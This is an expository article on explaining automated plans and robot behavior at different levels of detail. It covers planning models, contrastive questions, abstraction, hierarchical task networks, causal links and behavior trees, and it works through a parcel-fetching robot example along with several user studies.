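# Levels of abstraction in explaining automated plans and robot behavior

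## What a plan explanation is and what "level of detail" can mean

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out courses of action in advance. A planner is a program that computes a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) lists energy grids, warehouses, air traffic control, search and rescue, and healthcare among the fields that now use planners. People in those fields have to approve plans, work beside the machines that carry them out, and notice when a plan is wrong. The plan alone is of limited help to them because, as *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) points out, it shows how to reach a goal but not the reasons for the choices in it.

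Explainable planning is the study of how to give the reasons for a plan. Its methods produce explanations at very different levels of detail. A robot that turns away from where its user expects it to go could display "fetching your parcel", or it could report its battery charge and the minimum charge for using the lift. Both messages may be true, and which one helps depends on who reads it and what they need it for.

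### The planning model

Suppose a service robot is at the reception desk on the ground floor of an office building, and the receptionist wants a parcel from the third floor. The robot's planner uses a planning model, which Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, write as a tuple ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is the set of state facts, which are statements that can be true or false, and a state is the set of facts that are true at a given time. A is the set of actions, I is the starting state, G is the set of facts that must be true at the end, and C is the cost of each action.

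Two facts are true at the start: the robot is on the ground floor, and the parcel is on the third. The battery is at 41%, so "the battery is above 50%" is false. The goal is for reception to have the parcel. The robot has five available actions, each with a duration in minutes.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | robot on ground floor | battery above 50% | nothing | 10 |
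| Ride up | robot on ground floor, battery above 50% | robot on third floor | robot on ground floor | 3 |
| Pick up | robot on third floor, parcel on third floor | robot holds parcel | parcel on third floor | 1 |
| Ride down | robot on third floor | robot on ground floor | robot on third floor | 3 |
| Hand over | robot on ground floor, robot holds parcel | reception has parcel | robot holds parcel | 1 |

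The preconditions of an action *a*, written pre(*a*), are the facts that must hold before it can run, and its effects are the facts it changes. The action can run in a state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and running it produces the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), where del(*a*) is the set of facts it makes false and add(*a*) is the set it makes true. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action can run when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal, and it is optimal if no valid plan has a lower cost. Here the optimal plan is to recharge, ride up, pick up, ride down and hand over, at a cost of 18.

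Some systems instead compute a policy, which *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) defines as a mapping from every state to an action. If a colleague has already carried the parcel downstairs, the plan fails at the "pick up" step, but a policy still gives a next action. A policy is harder to describe than a plan because it covers every state and has no single sequence of steps.

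### What people ask about a plan

The receptionist sees the robot roll to the charger and asks about it. If she asks "What will you do?", she wants the plan itself, and the list of five steps answers her. If she asks "Why are you recharging?", she may want to know the role of that step, which is to bring the battery above the 50% needed to ride up later. If she asks "Why don't you go straight to the lift?", she wants a comparison with another plan. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera make a similar distinction for robots in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*. A robot can answer questions about what it will do, how and why from its current plan and its knowledge of the situation, but to answer "why this instead of that?" it has to work out events that never took place.

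The wording of a question does not always show what kind of explanation the person wants. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) observe in *Explainable Planning* that when someone asks "Why did you do that?" about a step in a long plan, they may be unable to see which later action the step supports. In their example, a planner for an electricity network reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because demand during the evening peak will be too high to leave any room for reconfiguring the network. In a short plan, the same question is more likely to mean "I would have done something else". Neither questioner learns anything from being told that the step brought the goal closer.

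A question of the form "why this rather than that?" is a contrastive question, and the alternative that the user expected is the foil. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things to one another, gives the example of someone asking why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since the heat would have been a reason for that too. Similarly, the robot's low battery explains why it recharged rather than riding up at once, but not why it recharged rather than having someone swap the battery.

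Users may state the foil in full, leave it implicit, or give only part of it, as in "why is there no trip to the print room?", which covers every plan containing such a trip. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, a good answer lets the user check that the foil either lacks the property the plan was meant to have or is no better than the plan. The receptionist's foil, which is to ride up, pick up, ride down and hand over, fails because its first action cannot be executed. It would cost 8 instead of 18, so an answer about cost would only strengthen the receptionist's objection.

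Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants videos of plans in three settings and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions, six were "what" and five were "how". They classed 89.9% of the questions as contrastive and aimed at a particular decision in the plan. That figure depends partly on the classification, because the largest group, 75 questions, asked why an action was in the plan "rather than not being used". The alternative in these questions is only the absence of the action, which does little to narrow the answer. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reports the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that answering such a question amounts to listing all the causes. Other philosophers in the same survey deny that every why-question has an unstated alternative, and think that people also ask plain questions out of curiosity.

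The study also concerned people who knew the planning model well. Krarup and colleagues report that when engineers introduced a planner to automate drilling, users at first asked mostly about the model as a whole, and asked about single steps only once they trusted it. Newcomers may not be able to ask a precise question at all; lay users often struggled to do so in a pilot study described in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026).

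### Why a simpler model accepts plans that fail

The receptionist's foil is sensible for someone who has never thought about the robot's battery. In the receptionist's version of the planning model, riding up needs only a robot on the ground floor. This version is an abstraction of the planner's model, meaning a less detailed model in which every plan of the original still works and other plans may work too. Sreedharan and colleagues define a model that leaves out a set of facts Λ as an abstraction of the original if, for every action that leads from state *s*₁ to state *s*₂ in the original, the model has a corresponding action that leads from *s*₁ \ Λ to *s*₂ \ Λ.

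The simplest way to build an abstract model is to remove the facts in Λ from every state, precondition and effect, and from the goal. Any action *a* that could run in a state *s* can still run, because pre(*a*) ⊆ *s* implies pre(*a*) \ Λ ⊆ *s* \ Λ. It also changes the remaining facts as it did before. Applying this argument to each step shows that any valid plan remains valid in the abstract model, where its last state contains the remaining goal facts.

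The argument does not work in reverse. If we remove the battery from the model, "ride up" can run at the start and the receptionist's four-step plan reaches the goal, but the real robot would not get into the lift. Removing a condition can only make actions easier, so when an abstract model is wrong, it permits too much. Sreedharan and colleagues note that, at the extreme, a model with all its facts removed represents a user to whom every plan seems feasible.

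A plan that fails in an abstract model will therefore also fail in the full model, although success in the abstract model does not guarantee success in the full one. Suppose a visitor asks why the robot does not pick up the parcel without leaving the ground floor. That plan fails even in the model without the battery, so the robot can explain why without mentioning charge levels. Answering the receptionist's question does require the missing fact. The idea behind model reconciliation is to supply such facts until the plan makes sense in the user's own model.

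*Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) gives the same structure to a Mars rover that returns to its lander before collecting a rock sample. An operator who expects the rover to drive directly to the rock is using a model that leaves out the fact that sampling requires a battery above 75%. The paper's way of dropping a fact is more cautious than deleting it. If the fact was a precondition, the action's effects become uncertain, so the abstract model allows for the possibility that the action achieves nothing.

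Papers use different names for this property, so readers have to check how each one defines "sound" and "complete." *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) uses "logically complete" for an abstraction that preserves every valid plan, whereas the rover paper uses "sound abstraction" for much the same relation. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) uses a framework where soundness and completeness are separate properties.

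### Four things that "level" can mean

Abstraction in this exact sense is only one of the changes that papers describe as moving to a higher or lower level. The parcel example shows four distinct changes of this kind.

| What changes | Finer version | Coarser version |
|---|---|---|
| Steps grouped into a larger task | "Ride up, pick up, ride down, hand over" | "Fetch the parcel" |
| Facts dropped from the model | Riding up requires the ground floor and a battery above 50% | Riding up requires the ground floor |
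| Less technical words | "State of charge is below the lift threshold" | "The battery is too low for the lift" |
| Less said | "The battery is below 50%, recharging takes ten minutes, and the parcel will arrive in eighteen" | "The battery is below 50%" |

Grouping steps gives the user fewer, larger units and can leave the planning model unchanged. A receptionist who hears "fetch the parcel" may still know all about the robot's battery. Dropping facts, however, can change which plans appear to work, though it doesn't always. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a robot stacking blocks, where the formal derivation of a plan repeatedly includes the fact that each block has a color. If every block has a color in every possible starting state, this fact rules nothing out, and an explanation can omit it without changing which plans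 appear to work. Battery level is different because it can rule plans out.

Rewording an explanation does not change the facts or which plans are valid. It matters most when the machine's internal representation is meaningless to people. For such systems, *Bridging the Gap* (2020) proposes explanations built from concepts that the user already associates with the task, each either true or false in a given state. According to the paper, demonstrating the failed alternative may not help, because the user may watch a move fail without recognizing why.

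Shortening an explanation means selecting what to include. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* treats this as a separate task. One component translates an explanation into the user's vocabulary, and further steps select among several explanations or summarize them. According to the paper, the tasks overlap somewhat because a coarser abstraction or a fixed vocabulary also shortens the text.

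This overlap makes it easy to mistake length for level. *Mind the Prompt* (2026), which uses a language model to write plan explanations, sets the level of detail separately from tone and format, but one of its settings reads "in high detail (long answer)". Two messages from the parcel robot show how length and level can differ. One is "SoC 41%, lift minimum 50%", where SoC stands for state of charge. The other is more than forty words long: "The robot is fetching your parcel. The robot first has something to prepare, and then it will go to the place where the parcel is, take it, come back to the desk and give it to you. There is nothing you need to do in the meantime." The short message is technical and contains the one fact that rules out the receptionist's foil, while the long one is plain and abstract and doesn't answer the question.

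In the rover example, Sreedharan and colleagues similarly suggest telling a general operator that the rover needs a new battery pack to observe a sandstorm for 30 minutes without interruption. For the lead designer, the shorter explanation "I am carrying battery-pack #00920" is enough, but only because the designer knows what that pack cannot do.

People tend to change several of these things at once when they explain something. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, a doctor speaks differently to a patient than to other doctors. Both the jargon and the facts taken for granted change. Experimenters need to separate such changes, because a result that "more detail helped" could be due to an added fact, a familiar word or a longer text.

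### Explaining a plan and choosing a readable one

A robot can also reduce the need for explanation by behaving in a way that people understand. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, distinguish three qualities of such behavior. An explicable plan is close to what an observer who knows the goal expects. A predictable plan leaves little doubt about the remaining steps, and a legible plan leaves little doubt about which goal the robot is pursuing. They illustrate explicability with a robot that may do better to take a detour because its protruding arm might hit a wall. The detour looks like a mistake to anyone who has not considered the arm.

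These qualities can conflict. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, found in experiments that a legible motion need not be predictable. A robot may have to swing wide of the direct path to show early that it is heading for the lift and not for the door beside it. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, tested such exaggerated movements on novice users. The exaggeration made the robot's intent clearer up to a limit, beyond which it confused users and made them less confident that they knew what the robot was doing. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, found on standard planning problems that more legible plans were generally less efficient, and that some problems allowed more legibility than others.

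Legible planning changes what the robot does, while explanation changes only what the user knows about the plan. Legible planning cannot always replace explanation. The receptionist expects the parcel robot to go straight to the lift, but its battery is too low for that, so the robot has to recharge first and the receptionist needs to know why.

Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish the end user from the person who designs the planning model and the person who designs the planning algorithm, and all of them might ask why the robot is at the charger. The receptionist may only want to predict when the parcel will arrive. The technician who set the 50% threshold may suspect that it is too high, and needs to see that number, which the receptionist could do without. Anyone choosing a level of detail has to decide which of these people should get which level, and for what purpose.

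## Explaining a step by the larger task it serves

When the parcel robot displays "fetching your parcel", it groups four steps under one name. A plan that is only a list of actions contains no such grouping. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the person who writes the planning model supplies the grouping in advance. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) describes how an HTN planner breaks each task it receives into simpler subtasks until only directly executable actions remain. Tasks that need breaking down are called compound tasks, and the directly executable ones are called primitive actions.

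The planner does this with methods. A method pairs a compound task with a sequence of tasks that can replace it, and one task may have several methods. *Generating Instructions at Different Levels of Abstraction* (2020) compares methods to the rules of a formal grammar, which replace one symbol with a string of others. In a model of the parcel robot, the compound task "get to the third floor" might have two methods. One replaces it with "ride up" alone, and the other replaces it with "recharge" followed by "ride up". With the battery at 41%, only the longer method gives a plan that works. If the receptionist asks why the robot is recharging, it can answer that this is part of getting to the third floor.

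A step can also be explained by what it does for later steps. A causal link records that one step makes a fact true, that a later step has this fact as a precondition, and that no step in between makes it false. In the parcel plan, a causal link connects "recharge" to "ride up" because recharging brings the battery above 50%, which "ride up" requires. Hybrid planning combines causal links with task hierarchies. Its compound tasks have their own preconditions and effects, and the planner may add a task to a plan because another step needs its effects, even if no method included it.

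### A proof that a step is necessary

A finished hybrid plan contains only primitive actions, but the planning process leaves a record of which task each action came from. *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users* (Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues, 2012) turns this record into logical statements. CR(*s*, *p*, *s*′) means that step *s* supplies fact *p* to step *s*′. DR(*s*, *m*, *s*′) means that method *m* introduced step *s* when the planner broke down the compound task *s*′. Nec(*s*) means that *s* is necessary, and an explanation of *s* is a proof of Nec(*s*). Four rules produce these proofs. In the notation, "goal" is an artificial last step whose preconditions are the goal facts, and "top" is an artificial task that contains everything in the assigned problem.

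| Rule | A step is necessary if... | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | it makes a goal fact true | ∃*g* CR(*s*, *g*, goal) ⇒ Nec(*s*) |
| Cause | it supplies a precondition of a necessary step | ∃*s*′, *p* [CR(*s*, *p*, *s*′) ∧ Nec(*s*′)] ⇒ Nec(*s*) |
| Assignment | the assigned problem contains it | DR(*s*, *m*_top, top) ⇒ Nec(*s*) |
| Decomposition | it is part of a necessary compound task | ∃*s*′, *m* [DR(*s*, *m*, *s*′) ∧ Nec(*s*′)] ⇒ Nec(*s*) |

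The paper's example is an assistant that guides someone through sending a photo from a smartphone. The user wants to know why the plan includes "enter album". The proof starts from the assigned problem and works back to that step:

1. The assigned problem contains "send picture", so by the assignment rule "send picture" is necessary.
2. The method for sending by e-mail introduced "press send by e-mail" as part of "send picture", so by the decomposition rule "press send by e-mail" is necessary.
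3. "Select picture" supplies the fact that a picture is selected, which is a precondition of "press send by e-mail". By the cause rule, "select picture" is necessary.
4. "Enter album" supplies the fact that the phone is in album mode, which is a precondition of "select picture". By the cause rule again, "enter album" is necessary.

Reading the proof from the bottom up answers the user's question. The user enters the album to select a picture, selects a picture to be able to press the e-mail button, and presses the button as part of sending the picture.

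Most of this explanation is about individual button presses. A coarser one would relate "send picture" to "display picture", the compound task that contains "enter album" and "select picture". The finished plan has no causal links between compound tasks, so Seegebarth and colleagues add two rules that lift a link from a step to the task containing it:

- If *x* is part of the compound task *t*, and *s* supplies a fact to *x*, then *s* supplies it to *t*: DR(*x*, *m*, *t*) ∧ CR(*s*, *p*, *x*) ⇒ CR(*s*, *p*, *t*).
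- If *x* is part of the compound task *t*, and *x* supplies a fact to *s*, then *t* supplies it to *s*: DR(*x*, *m*, *t*) ∧ CR(*x*, *p*, *s*) ⇒ CR(*t*, *p*, *s*).

"Select picture" supplies the selected picture to "press send by e-mail". The second rule makes "display picture" the supplier because "select picture" is part of it. The first rule makes "send picture" the recipient because "press send by e-mail" is part of it. The result is CR(display picture, picture selected, send picture). The user can now hear that entering the album is part of displaying the picture, and that displaying it selects the picture to send. The explanation no longer mentions album mode or the e-mail button.

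A compound task should not inherit every link of its parts. "Press send" requires a recipient, but "choose recipient" supplies it and both steps are part of "send picture", so Seegebarth and colleagues do not count the recipient as something "send picture" needs from outside. The two lifting rules as printed lack this exception, and would also imply that "choose recipient" supplies the recipient to "send picture", which already contains that step.

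Even after the steps are lifted, the facts that link them can be too detailed. According to the lifted links, "send picture" is necessary because it achieves the goal of having a picture attached to an e-mail, but people rarely send a photo for that reason. Seegebarth and colleagues let the modeler define coarser facts. "Picture transferred" is true if the picture is attached and the e-mail sent, if it is printed and the fax sent, or if it is attached and a multimedia message sent. A further rule replaces any of these combinations with the coarser fact. The explanation of "send picture" is then that the user's goal is to transfer the picture to someone, which Seegebarth and colleagues call "plausible, albeit trivial".

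The method also answers questions about order, but a statement about order that is true of primitive actions can be false of the larger tasks that contain them. In a variant of the example, the user enters the album, finds no suitable picture, switches to the camera, takes one and then selects it. "Take picture" supplies the picture that "display picture" needs. If both were primitive actions, taking the picture would have to end before displaying it began. But "display picture" is a compound task that began when the user entered the album, so the rules establish only that taking the picture ends before displaying it ends. It would therefore be wrong to say of the compound task that "you take the picture before you display it."

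### Choosing among thousands of proofs

If the planner is sound, every proof gives a valid reason for a step in the plan. But the proof relies on the planning model. If the technician set the parcel robot's 50% threshold too high, a proof that recharging is necessary will be formally correct but won't help find the mistake.

Seegebarth and colleagues also use "necessary" narrowly, for a step that cannot be removed from this particular plan without making it unexecutable, and they point out that a different plan might not need the step. *User-Centered Planning*, by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, describes a proof that a step is necessary as an account of the step's purpose within the plan. That description fits the rules better, because under the decomposition rule every step that a method introduces counts as necessary, even if nothing later uses its effects. Such a proof does not answer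 a contrastive question like "why e-mail rather than fax?", because it does not compare the two options.

Friedman, Goldman and colleagues (2020) get closer to such comparisons in *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context*. They extended the HTN planner SHOP3 to record which earlier steps, parts of the model and information sources each part of a plan depends on. In their demonstration, an aerial vehicle and a ground rover can each photograph the same target, and their routes depend on an elevation map and a terrain map. The user can remove a map, a vehicle or a whole class of actions from the display and see whether the goal still has support. This shows whether the existing plan could still work without the removed item, but not what a new plan would look like.

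One step can have many proofs, because each causal link may be lifted or left alone and a step may supply several others. Seegebarth and colleagues counted the proofs for each step in a plan with 26 primitive actions, which the planner had produced by breaking down 21 compound tasks. Given two seconds for each of these 47 actions and tasks, their program found between 1 and 8,147 proofs per step, with an average of 961. It found all the proofs within the limit for 37 steps. Finding one proof is easy, since almost any chain of links leads back to the goal or the assigned problem, but the number of proofs can grow exponentially with a step's distance from the goal.

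Seegebarth and colleagues give no procedure for choosing an explanation, but they suggest considering its length, the importance of its steps and whether the user knows the tasks it mentions. Someone who has taken many pictures with the phone needs to hear only "obtain a picture", without instructions for switching to the camera. A system could also leave out a link that the user can fill in, although the remaining text would no longer be a complete proof. The researchers left the question of which explanations people prefer to future user studies.

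### The home-theater assistant

Ulm University's *PANDA Explanation* tool is based on this method. It takes a plan from the university's PANDA planner and the sequence of changes that produced the plan, and explains in English or German why the user has to do an action at all or do it before another. The approach in *User-Centered Planning* turns proofs into text by filling in fixed sentence patterns. In one example, the user plugs a cable into an amplifier to connect it to a Blu-ray player. The text explains that this gives the amplifier the audio signal it needs when the user connects it to the television, which then has sound, as the user wanted. The proof applies rules six times, but the text covers only three of these applications. Bercher and colleagues considered the lifting of causal links too obvious to mention.

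The cable example comes from *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain* (2014), in which Bercher, Biundo and colleagues built and tested an assistant that helps people set up a home theater. The assistant presents one connection at a time, highlighting the right sockets in photographs. If a cable turns out to be broken, it looks for another plan, often a more complicated one with adapters. Bercher and colleagues expect explanations to matter most when the instructions change like this, for reasons the user may not have noticed.

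For the experiment, Bercher and colleagues turned one fixed run of the assistant, with no broken cable, into a slide show. They randomly assigned 59 people to two groups. Everyone had to connect a satellite receiver, a Blu-ray player, an amplifier and a television, using an adapter for one connection. The 29 people in the control group received only the instructions. The other 30 also saw two plan explanations at fixed points, without asking for them. The longer explanation began with the goal of getting the Blu-ray player's video signal to the television and then traced the signal through each cable and adapter.

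Bercher and colleagues expected the explanations to make people more certain that they had connected everything correctly. On a five-point scale, average certainty was 4.50 in the group with explanations and 4.66 in the control group. The group with explanations also rated the assistant slightly lower overall, at 25.8 out of 30 against 27.4. Neither difference was statistically significant. People who doubted that they could have managed with the manuals alone liked the assistant better, but this is not evidence about the explanations, because both groups had the assistant.

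The paper offers several reasons for the result. A wiring mistake does little harm and users can find it by turning the devices on, so participants may have found an unrequested argument about correctness annoying. Some may have suspected that the experimenters were trying to talk them into something false. The control group's certainty was so close to the maximum that the explanations had little room to raise it. More certainty would not necessarily have been better, since some participants said they were "certain" after forgetting to connect some of the cables. The study did not measure whether people understood the plan better, and it compared explanations only with no explanation, so it provides no evidence about which level of detail works best.

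### When causal links mislead

Lindner and Olz (2022), in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, object to using causal links as explanations. Many systems turn a causal link into a sentence of the form "the robot does A to achieve *e*, which enables B". Lindner and Olz describe a robot that has to serve a coke and keep the fridge stocked. The fridge holds one can, so the robot can refill it only when there is no coke inside. Serving the coke meets this precondition, so a causal link runs from serving to refilling. The resulting explanation is that the robot serves the coke to empty the fridge, which enables it to refill the fridge.

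In the logic of Seegebarth and colleagues, this is a valid proof that serving the coke is necessary. In a better proof, serving the coke achieves the goal of having served it, but both proofs follow from the rules. Lindner and Olz show that telling the system to prefer links that lead directly to a goal fails if the robot's goal is to get paid and payment requires that it has served the coke, because then neither link leads directly to a goal. Lifting the links to compound tasks would not help either, since a larger task inherits the misleading link along with the others.

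Causal links can also be missing where people see an obvious reason. For example, a robot might apologize after passing too close to someone. Apologizing has no preconditions, so no causal link connects it to the violation it makes up for. Skipping links to shorten an explanation can also reverse its meaning. Serving the coke enables refilling, and refilling puts a coke in the fridge, but it would be absurd to conclude that the robot serves the coke to have one in the fridge.

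Lindner and Olz propose separating facts that make an action possible from facts that make it necessary. A fact that holds just before an action is a "demander" of that action if, had the fact been false, the robot could have skipped the action and still reached the goal with some selection of the later actions, in their original order. A precondition that is not a demander is a "proper enabler". The robot can then explain that serving the coke leaves the fridge empty, which requires refilling it. Likewise, the violation requires the apology even though it is not a precondition of apologizing.

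The parcel robot's low battery is a demander of recharging, because the other four steps would have been enough if the battery were above 50%. A low battery is not a precondition of "recharge", so no causal link contains this fact. An explanation based on demanders would be "the battery is not above 50%, which requires recharging", and the receptionist would learn from it why the robot cannot go straight to the lift.

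Lindner and Olz demonstrated the method on a robot that asks someone to open a laboratory door, drives through, and asks them to close it again so that noise does not reach the office. Computing and wording the explanations for this three-step plan took 120 milliseconds. Longer plans may take far more time, because deciding whether a fact is a demander is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Lindner and Olz did not test the new explanations on users. They also left open when a robot can safely skip intermediate links to shorten its account of a long plan.

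### What a compound task needs and achieves

Lifted links show what a compound task contributes to one plan. A user may also want to know what the task needs and achieves whenever the robot carries it out. In the most common form of HTN planning, a compound task has a name and methods but no preconditions or effects that would state this. In hybrid planning, the modeler specifies them, and *More than a Name?*, by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, discusses criteria for checking that each method does what its task is supposed to do.

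Olz, Biundo and Bercher (2021), in *Revealing Hidden Preconditions and Effects of Compound HTN Planning Tasks*, infer a compound task's preconditions and effects from its methods. Let *E*(*c*) be the set of states in which at least one way of carrying out task *c* can run. The mandatory preconditions of *c* are the facts that hold in all of these states (⋂*E*(*c*)). Its guaranteed positive effects are the facts that hold after every executable way of carrying out *c* from any of these states, minus the mandatory preconditions. For example, "get to C" ends with the truck at C whichever route it takes, so being at C is a guaranteed effect. Effects that only some ways of carrying out *c* produce are called "possible effects".

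Under these definitions, the parcel robot's task "get to the third floor" has one mandatory precondition, that the robot is on the ground floor. Its guaranteed positive effects are that the robot is on the third floor and that its battery is above 50%, since it either had enough charge or recharged on the way. The receptionist believes that the robot only needs to be on the ground floor to go up, which is true of this larger task but not of "ride up". She could plan around the task without knowing about the battery, as long as she did not mind waiting ten more minutes for the parcel.

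Computing these facts exactly is as hard as planning itself, so Olz, Biundo and Bercher also give a much faster approximation that ignores whether the actions in a method can run. Any mandatory precondition it finds is correct, but it can miss some preconditions and guaranteed effects. For "get to the third floor", it would miss the guarantee that the battery is above 50%, because it would treat riding up on a low battery as possible. *An Extensive Empirical Evaluation of Inferring Preconditions and Effects of Compound Tasks* (Olz, Lodemann and colleagues, 2025) compares the exact and approximate results on standard planning problems. So far, researchers have mostly used the inferred facts to speed up planners, and a planner that used them won every track for fully ordered tasks at the 2023 International Planning Competition.

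Olz, Wierzba and colleagues, in *Towards Improving the Comprehension of HTN Planning Domains*, tested whether the inferred facts help people too. They showed 200 people with programming skills a task hierarchy for a robot arm that draws the letters L and U on a grid of nine positions. Participants had to work out which positions the arm would have visited after each task. The half who also saw the inferred preconditions and effects of the compound tasks made a median of 6 mistakes, compared with 8 in the other half, a statistically significant difference (p = .03, one-sided). No single question showed a significant difference.

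The inferred effects shown on the screen already contained the answers to the questions about the letter L, so a median of 6 mistakes is high. About two thirds of the participants reported problems understanding or completing the task, and Olz, Wierzba and colleagues suspect that their short tutorial on HTN planning was insufficient. The participants were trying to understand a planning model, as the engineer who maintains it would, so the result may not apply to a receptionist who wants to understand one plan.

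### Who writes the hierarchy

These explanations all depend on someone having divided the work into sensible tasks. *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (2025) lists the need for experts to define tasks and methods, and the difficulty of checking and maintaining the result, among the main obstacles to hierarchical planning. It tries using language models to do the modeling. *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (2026) attaches a description of its meaning to each compound task, so that a program can check whether the robot has accomplished it. Such descriptions might also be useful in explanations, but a hierarchy that helps a planner find plans need not match how users think about the work.

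Researchers have recently paid more attention to building hierarchies than to explaining plans with them. The hierarchical planning workshop at ICAPS (2025), a conference on automated planning, invited papers on plan explanation, but no paper in its program has the subject in its title. Nor do any papers accepted at the conference's workshops on explainable planning, *HAXP* (2025) and *HAXP* (2026), have hierarchical plans in their titles. Robots can also get their task structure without an HTN planner, such as from behavior trees, which are control programs that arrange actions under larger tasks.

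## Explaining robots that run behavior trees or goal-based programs

People usually write a robot's behavior tree by hand, though some systems generate one from a planner's output. In *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems*, Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 people who work with behavior trees, and 23 of them used no planning algorithm to create or change the trees. A hand-written tree lacks the causal links that Seegebarth and colleagues use to prove that a step is necessary, so an explanation has to be based on the tree itself.

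### How a behavior tree runs

The leaves of a behavior tree are action nodes, which do something, and condition nodes, which check something. The nodes above them control which leaf runs next. While the robot works, the program repeatedly sends a signal called a tick from the root down through the tree. Each node that receives a tick returns "success", "failure" or "running" to its parent. A sequence node ticks its children from left to right and succeeds only if all of them succeed. A fallback node ticks its children in the same order but stops as soon as one succeeds. A decorator node has a single child and modifies its result, for example by trying again after a failure.

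In a behavior tree for the parcel robot, "get to the third floor" could be a sequence with two children. The first is a fallback node with the condition "battery above 50%" and the action "recharge". The second is the action "ride up". With the battery at 41%, the condition fails, so the fallback node ticks "recharge", which returns "running". Every later tick checks the battery again. Once the charge passes 50%, the condition succeeds and the sequence moves on to "ride up". The robot recharges because the battery check failed, without computing a plan that includes recharging.

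### Why the tree is not a hierarchy of purposes

In this small tree, the node above "ride up" happens to be the reason for riding up. Larger trees contain many nodes that give no reason for anything. Han, Giger and colleagues (2021), in *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, programmed a one-armed mobile robot to collect the parts of a gearbox from several stations. The part of their tree for picking up a screw looks roughly like this:

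- Fallback "go pick screw"
  - Sequence "go pick screw"
    - Retry
      - "Move to screw station"
    - Retry
      - Sequence without a name
        - Sequence "detect screw": lift torso, look at table, detect screw
        - Fallback "pick screw"
          - Sequence "pick screw": several arm movements and "check if grasped"
          - "Reset arm"
  - Ask a person for help

The robot looks at the table to detect the screw, so the parent node gives a sensible reason for the action. The next node up is a sequence that exists only because a retry node can have just one child. Above the retry node are two nodes called "go pick screw", and the upper one lets the robot ask for help if the lower one fails. A program that explained the action by going up the tree one parent at a time would soon give the user "to retry" as the reason for detecting the screw.

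Han and colleagues therefore label parts of the tree as the goal, subgoals, steps and actions. The root is the goal, here "build a gearbox kit". The programmer marks each subgoal with a special "subtree" node. Steps are the named tasks below a subgoal, and actions are the leaves. To simplify the tree, Han and colleagues ignore decorators and any control node that has a child with the same name. The subgoal "go pick screw" then has three steps: moving to the station, detecting the screw and picking it up.

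The program answers a fixed set of questions by searching the tree from the node that is running.

| Question | Where the program looks | Answer while the robot looks at the table |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | The running node | Look at table |
| Why are you doing this? | The nearest node above with a different name, ignoring decorators | Detect screw |
| What is your subgoal? | The nearest subtree node above | Go pick screw |
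| What is your goal? | The root | Build a gearbox kit |
| How do you achieve your subgoal? | The first named nodes below the subgoal | Move to screw station, detect screw, pick screw |

A user can move up by asking about the subgoal and then the goal, and down by asking how the robot achieves either of them. However, "Why?" always starts from the running node, so asking it twice gives the same answer. "How?" works only for the goal and subgoals, so a user who hears "detect screw" cannot ask how the robot does that.

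The answers also depend on the names the programmer chose. Han and colleagues applied the method to a simulated taxi, which explained one action as "I drop off passenger in order to go drop off passenger." The two names differ by one word, so the program treated the second as a reason for the first.

The named nodes in a tree also do not always match the parts that can run on their own. Users can ask the gearbox robot to carry out a task from the tree, such as "insert large gear". The program cannot run that node alone because it needs a position from "detect chuck" (the chuck is the part of the machine that receives the gear). The program searches up the tree for a node that contains everything the task needs, and finds a sequence without a name.

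### One failed grasp at two levels

Suppose the robot's gripper closes but misses the screw. "Check if grasped" fails, and so does the "pick screw" sequence. The fallback node above it resets the arm, and the retry node repeats the detection and the grasp.

If the user asks what went wrong, the program climbs the tree until it finds a fallback node whose first child failed or a retry node that has begun another attempt. It then searches below that node for the leaf that failed. The answer in the paper is "I could not go pick screw because check if grasped failed." When the robot is retrying a task, the answer also includes that task and the attempt number.

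A subgoal-level explanation is that the robot is trying again to pick up a screw. This may be enough for a worker waiting for the gearbox kit, who learns that it will be late and that the robot is already dealing with the problem. An action-level explanation is that the check for a screw in the gripper failed. This helps a technician more, because the robot runs that check only after finding the station and detecting a screw, so the fault is probably in the grasp. Neither explanation covers why the gripper missed. Han and colleagues suggest adding what the robot perceived and how its arm moved, perhaps on a monitor.

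Asking "What went wrong?" can also reveal facts that "Why are you doing this?" misses. If the receptionist asks why the parcel robot is recharging, the program searches upward from "recharge" and misses the battery condition, which is beside that action. Asking what went wrong would reveal the failed battery check, but the receptionist has no reason to think that anything went wrong.

Marfil and colleagues classify the method of Han and colleagues as answering "what", "how" and "why", but not "why this instead of that?" For the taxi, Han and colleagues do show the chosen route next to the one a person expected and highlight the differences, but the user can't see that one toll costs more than three extra moves. Their paper includes no user study, though *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) has since reported a user study of failure explanations for robots with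 behavior trees.

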